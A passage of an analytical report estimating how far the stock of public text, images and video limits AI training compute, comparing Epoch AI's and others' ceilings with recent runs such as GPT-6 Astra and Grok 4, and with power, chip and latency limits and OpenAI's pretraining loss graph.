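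| Estimate | Tokens counted | Tokens per parameter | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, for 2028 | 400 trillion effective | 20 | 5e28 |
| Nesov, smaller stock | 50 trillion, read once | 20 | 8e26 |
| Nesov, smaller stock | 50 trillion, read 16 times | about 48 | 8e28 |
| Nesov, smaller stock | 50 trillion, read 60 times | 60 | 9e29 |
| *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* | 100 trillion, read 20 times | 150 | 1.6e29 |
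| *Slowdown After 2028* | 100 trillion, read 14 times | 240 | 5e28 |

Nesov's two stocks, 50 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, would give 1.9e28 and 7.5e28 FLOP if every row used a fivefold gain from repetition and 20 tokens per parameter. The familiar figure lies between them. The estimates differ much less in the amount of good text than in how a developer would use it. This agreement is limited evidence about the stock, because Nesov's figures are round assumptions, not new measurements.

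### Images, video and Epoch AI's range for 2030

The widest published range is Epoch AI's estimate that data will allow training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP by 2030. The range is an 80% interval and counts images, video and audio as well as text. It is based on a stock of 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion effective tokens, which gives 6.1e28 to 1.6e32 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.

Epoch AI's interval extends a factor of about 50 above and below its midpoint, while an 80% interval for the text-only example above would extend a factor of 11 each way. Epoch AI keeps the ratio fixed at 20, so all of the extra uncertainty comes from the data.

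Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It based the video estimate on YouTube, which had around 14 billion videos averaging a little over ten minutes. For the image estimate, it assumed that people take about a trillion pictures a year.

Converting images into an equivalent number of text tokens is difficult. Epoch AI's central figure of 22 text tokens per image comes from an experimental system that encodes an image as 32 tokens from a small vocabulary. Each of those tokens carries 11 bits, compared with 16 for a typical text token, so 32 of them hold as much information as 22 text tokens. Epoch AI uses the same figure for a second of video. Other systems and arguments give anything from 2 to 290 tokens, a range that Epoch AI calls extremely rough.

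At 22 tokens each, the images and video add 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion of text, which raises the ceiling from 7.5e28 to 2.7e29 FLOP. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on the number of tokens assigned to each.

| Text tokens per image or second of video | Images and video (tokens) | Total with text (tokens) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 trillion | 540 trillion | 8.7e28 |
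| 22 | 440 trillion | 940 trillion | 2.7e29 |
| 290 | 5,800 trillion | 6,300 trillion | 1.2e31 |

Epoch AI's suggestion that other media could triple the data and allow training runs ten times as large is too generous. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, images and video together contribute slightly less than text does, and the ceiling rises by a factor of 3.5. Audio adds only another 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues earlier estimated 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, which would support Epoch AI's suggestion, but they gave no intervals for either estimate.

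To show how the top of the range could come about, Epoch AI works through an example with high values for most inputs:

1. Text amounts to 2,000 trillion tokens, four times the central estimate.
2. The internet holds 40 trillion images and seconds of video in total, worth 100 tokens each. They add 4,000 trillion tokens, for a total of 6,000 trillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12,000 trillion.
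4. Quality filters remove 80%, which leaves 2,400 trillion.
5. Developers train for 10 epochs, which gives 24,000 trillion.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training on that total would take 1.7e32 FLOP. The total is 48 times the 500 trillion tokens in the text-only estimate, so the ceiling is about 2,300 times as high. Images and video triple the tokens, so they multiply the compute by 9. Repeating the data for 10 epochs gives twice the fivefold gain in Epoch AI's central estimate, which quadruples the compute.

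The example treats 10 epochs as worth ten times the text. The effective-data formula gives a multiplier of 7.8, which lowers the result to about 1e32 FLOP, and capping the multiplier at five would lower it to 4e31. Even 4e31 FLOP is more than 500 times the text-only ceiling, so the top of the range depends mostly on the amount of text and on how much text pictures are worth.

The token counts don't establish whether images and video can replace text in training. Epoch AI notes that training on speech and text together can improve a model, but that too little research exists to conclude that images and video would help with language. Models that handled both text and images at the time used 10% to 40% image data, far less than the high-end example requires. If visual data taught a model little about language, the ceiling for language ability would stay close to the text-only one.

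Sparse models would lower the whole range. Epoch AI says these models could use up the data with a tenth of the compute or less, but leaves them out because their scaling laws were poorly understood. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the same stocks would support about 5e27 to 1.3e31 FLOP.

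## How the ceiling compares with actual and planned training runs

The largest training runs so far have used roughly 1e27 FLOP. The familiar ceiling of 5e28 FLOP is about 50 times higher, but reaching it would take only about seven times as much text, because the text needed grows with the square root of compute. The ceiling for a very sparse model, 4e27 FLOP, is four times the compute of the largest runs, and reaching it would take twice as much text.

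### The largest runs

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably larger. The New York Times put it at nearly 1e27 FLOP in October, and Bhatia gives the same figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates, so the figures for the two models are not independent.

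The hardware details OpenAI and Nvidia disclosed fit the estimate. OpenAI said the run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to perform 1e27 FLOP. Astra was trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, so the run could have taken under four months.

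Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | 5e28 ceiling: times the compute | 5e28 ceiling: times the text | 4e27 ceiling: times the compute | 4e27 ceiling: times the text |
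|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1e27 | 50 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Most 2026 Claude models | under 1e26 | over 500 | over 22 | over 40 | over 6 |

The text columns assume that each run had the same number of tokens per parameter as the ceiling beside it. A run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 200 trillion at 240 tokens per active parameter. The largest training set any developer has disclosed is one-fifth of that 200 trillion. If Astra is a very sparse model, OpenAI probably trained it on fewer than 240 tokens per active parameter, repeated some of the text, or used a lot of data from other sources.

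Planned hardware would bring runs closer to the lower ceiling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. A single run on all 400,000, as long and as efficient as Astra's, would reach about 4e27 FLOP, but OpenAI may divide the chips among several projects.

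Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 4e27 FLOP in about five and a half months, but 5e28 would take nearly six years. But Epoch AI also finds that the largest data center's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Which compute counts against the ceiling

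Only compute used for pretraining on public human text counts toward the ceiling. Developers also use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

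Reinforcement learning needs tasks, but the model produces most of the training tokens itself. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters could use 5e26 FLOP to generate and learn from about 63 trillion tokens of its own attempts. That is more than the largest disclosed pretraining set, and none of it comes from the stock of public text.

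Synthetic text, which models write for use in training, is also outside the ceiling, and so is the compute that produces it. Epoch AI estimated that compute for a case in which an existing model writes all the training text for a new one that will have ten times its training compute. To make the text good enough, the existing model reasons step by step, which multiplies its usual 2 FLOP per parameter by ten. The new model, if compute-optimal, has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. For each token, the two costs are:

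- writing: 2 × 10 = 20 FLOP per parameter of the existing model
- training: 6 × 3.2 = 19 FLOP per parameter of the existing model

Generating the text takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total roughly doubles. A developer with plenty of chips and too little text could accept that increase. For comparison, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

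In its 2024 report, Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative because nobody had yet shown the technique working in frontier pretraining. Synthetic text is most reliable in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In other fields, undetected errors limit how much extra compute can improve the text, and training heavily on model output may degrade a model.

Even a partial substitute for human text would raise the ceiling considerably. If half the training tokens were synthetic and as useful as human text, the same human text would support twice as many tokens and four times the compute. Rewritten web pages are a borderline case, because the wording is new but the facts come from the public stock.

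The ceiling also excludes private text and audiovisual data. Parekh notes that Google's products process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about ten times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for all public text. That figure measures traffic, including users' private requests and repeated readings of the same documents, so it is a poor guide to how much new text a developer could train on.

Parekh also cites Nvidia's Cosmos models, which were trained on 20 million hours of video, or about 9 quadrillion tokens (125,000 per second of video). At Epoch AI's central value of 22 text tokens per second, the same footage would equal only 1.6 trillion text tokens, less than a twentieth of the largest disclosed text dataset.

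### How developers divide their compute

There is little evidence on how training compute is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and most of it is indirect. According to a comment on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 covers both stages, pretraining used a little more than 2.5e26. The familiar ceiling would then be nearly 200 times Grok 4's pretraining compute, compared with 100 times its total.

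The same split for GPT-6 Astra would leave 5e26 FLOP for pretraining. The familiar ceiling would be 100 times that amount, and the sparse ceiling would be 8 times. The multiple for the text needed changes less, rising from 7 to 10 for the familiar ceiling and from 2 to 2.8 for the sparse one. These figures are only examples, because the published estimate for Astra does not include a breakdown.

Results from finished models confirm that reinforcement learning improves capability, but they don't measure how much compute it used. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

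Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress did not require better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

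If reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of training compute, the total can grow much faster than the demand for text. A run of 4e27 FLOP with a quarter of its compute in pretraining would need no more text than a run of 1e27 FLOP that was all pretraining.

### Power, chips and delays

Text is one of four limits that Epoch AI examined in its 2024 report on the growth of training compute until 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, and that power would be the first constraint and chips the second. The table shows how much effective text a compute-optimal run would need at each of the other three limits.

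| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Text at 20 tokens per parameter | Text at 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 2e29 | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |
| Chips | 9e29 | 1,700 trillion | 6,000 trillion |
| Delays, low end | 3e30 | 3,200 trillion | 11,000 trillion |
| Delays, high end | 1e32 | 18,000 trillion | 63,000 trillion |

The power estimate is scaled up from the training run for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, each of which needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

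By the same calculation, a run at the text ceiling would need only about 1.4 gigawatts in 2030. New Carlisle already has about 1.1 gigawatts, although its current chips are less efficient than the estimate assumes.

Projected chip supply allows more training compute than the stock of public text does. Epoch AI projected that developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. That range corresponds to 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, so even the low end is twice the usual text ceiling. The main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the fast memory that AI chips need.

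Communication delays matter only for runs much larger than one at the text ceiling. A model processes text in batches, and each batch has to pass through the layers in order, forward and then backward. Epoch AI counted eight matrix multiplications per layer that cannot overlap. At 13.7 microseconds each, a layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch, however many chips the developer has. With batches of 60 million tokens and delays close to this minimum, the largest compute-optimal model that a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. Under the same scaling rules, a run at the text ceiling, with 20 trillion parameters, would lose only two or three days to these delays. Communication between servers would add to that, but the run would still be far below the limit.

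Whether data would run short before power depends on what counts as data. Epoch AI's ranking includes images, video and audio, which raise the top of its data range to 2e32 FLOP. Its text-only ceiling of 8e28 FLOP and the familiar 5e28 figure are both below its central estimate for power. For a dense model pretrained only on text, data would therefore limit training before power did, unless the effective stock exceeded about 820 trillion tokens. Adding images and video at Epoch AI's central values brings the stock to about 940 trillion, just enough for power to be the first limit.

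For a very sparse model trained at 240 tokens per active parameter, even 940 trillion tokens would support only 2.2e28 FLOP. Data would limit training well before power did, unless other data made up most of the shortfall in text.

A run that spends a large share of its compute on reinforcement learning would need less text. If only a quarter of a 2e29 FLOP run were pretraining, it would use 5e28 FLOP, and 400 trillion tokens would be enough for a dense model. Power could also be scarcer than the central estimate. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, a 1-gigawatt campus supports only 1e28 FLOP, for which a dense model needs about 180 trillion tokens.

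Unlike the stock of text, power and chips limit only how much compute a developer can use in a given time, so training for twice as long allows twice as much compute. Epoch AI assumed training runs of two to nine months.

### OpenAI's graph of pretraining loss

If a shortage of text were already holding developers back, pretraining loss should fall more slowly as they add compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed OpenAI's own loss measurements in November 2026, as a first step toward its proposal that developers use loss to set shared safety limits.

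*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a graph of the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text held back from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. On average (geometric mean), GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the unreleased model gave it 48%.

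The perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little for almost three years before the recent drop. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, and that most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from work done after pretraining. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The drop after late 2025 makes it less likely that a shortage of text caused the flat stretch in the graph, but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI could have run short of human text and then found a good substitute. The graph gives dates but no dataset sizes, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

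The graph also omits training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the graph as evidence that pretraining is still improving, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Raschka also suggests that some gains may come from choices such as how much code to include in the training mix. Because the test text is code, a model trained on more code could do better on this test even if the supply of good prose had not changed. Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that better filtering could lower the loss too.

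OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. OpenAI also may not have adjusted the values for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the unadjusted graph would hide some of the progress since GPT-4. The losses also can't be compared with the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate as the irreducible loss for Chinchilla's training text, because code is more predictable than most writing.

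Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also falls over time. Most of the year's Claude models stayed below 1e26 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 63 trillion at 240 per active parameter. Anthropic could thus improve its released models with runs far below the familiar ceiling. However, McCandlish's figure does not cover the company's three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports a large further drop in loss for the newest of them.
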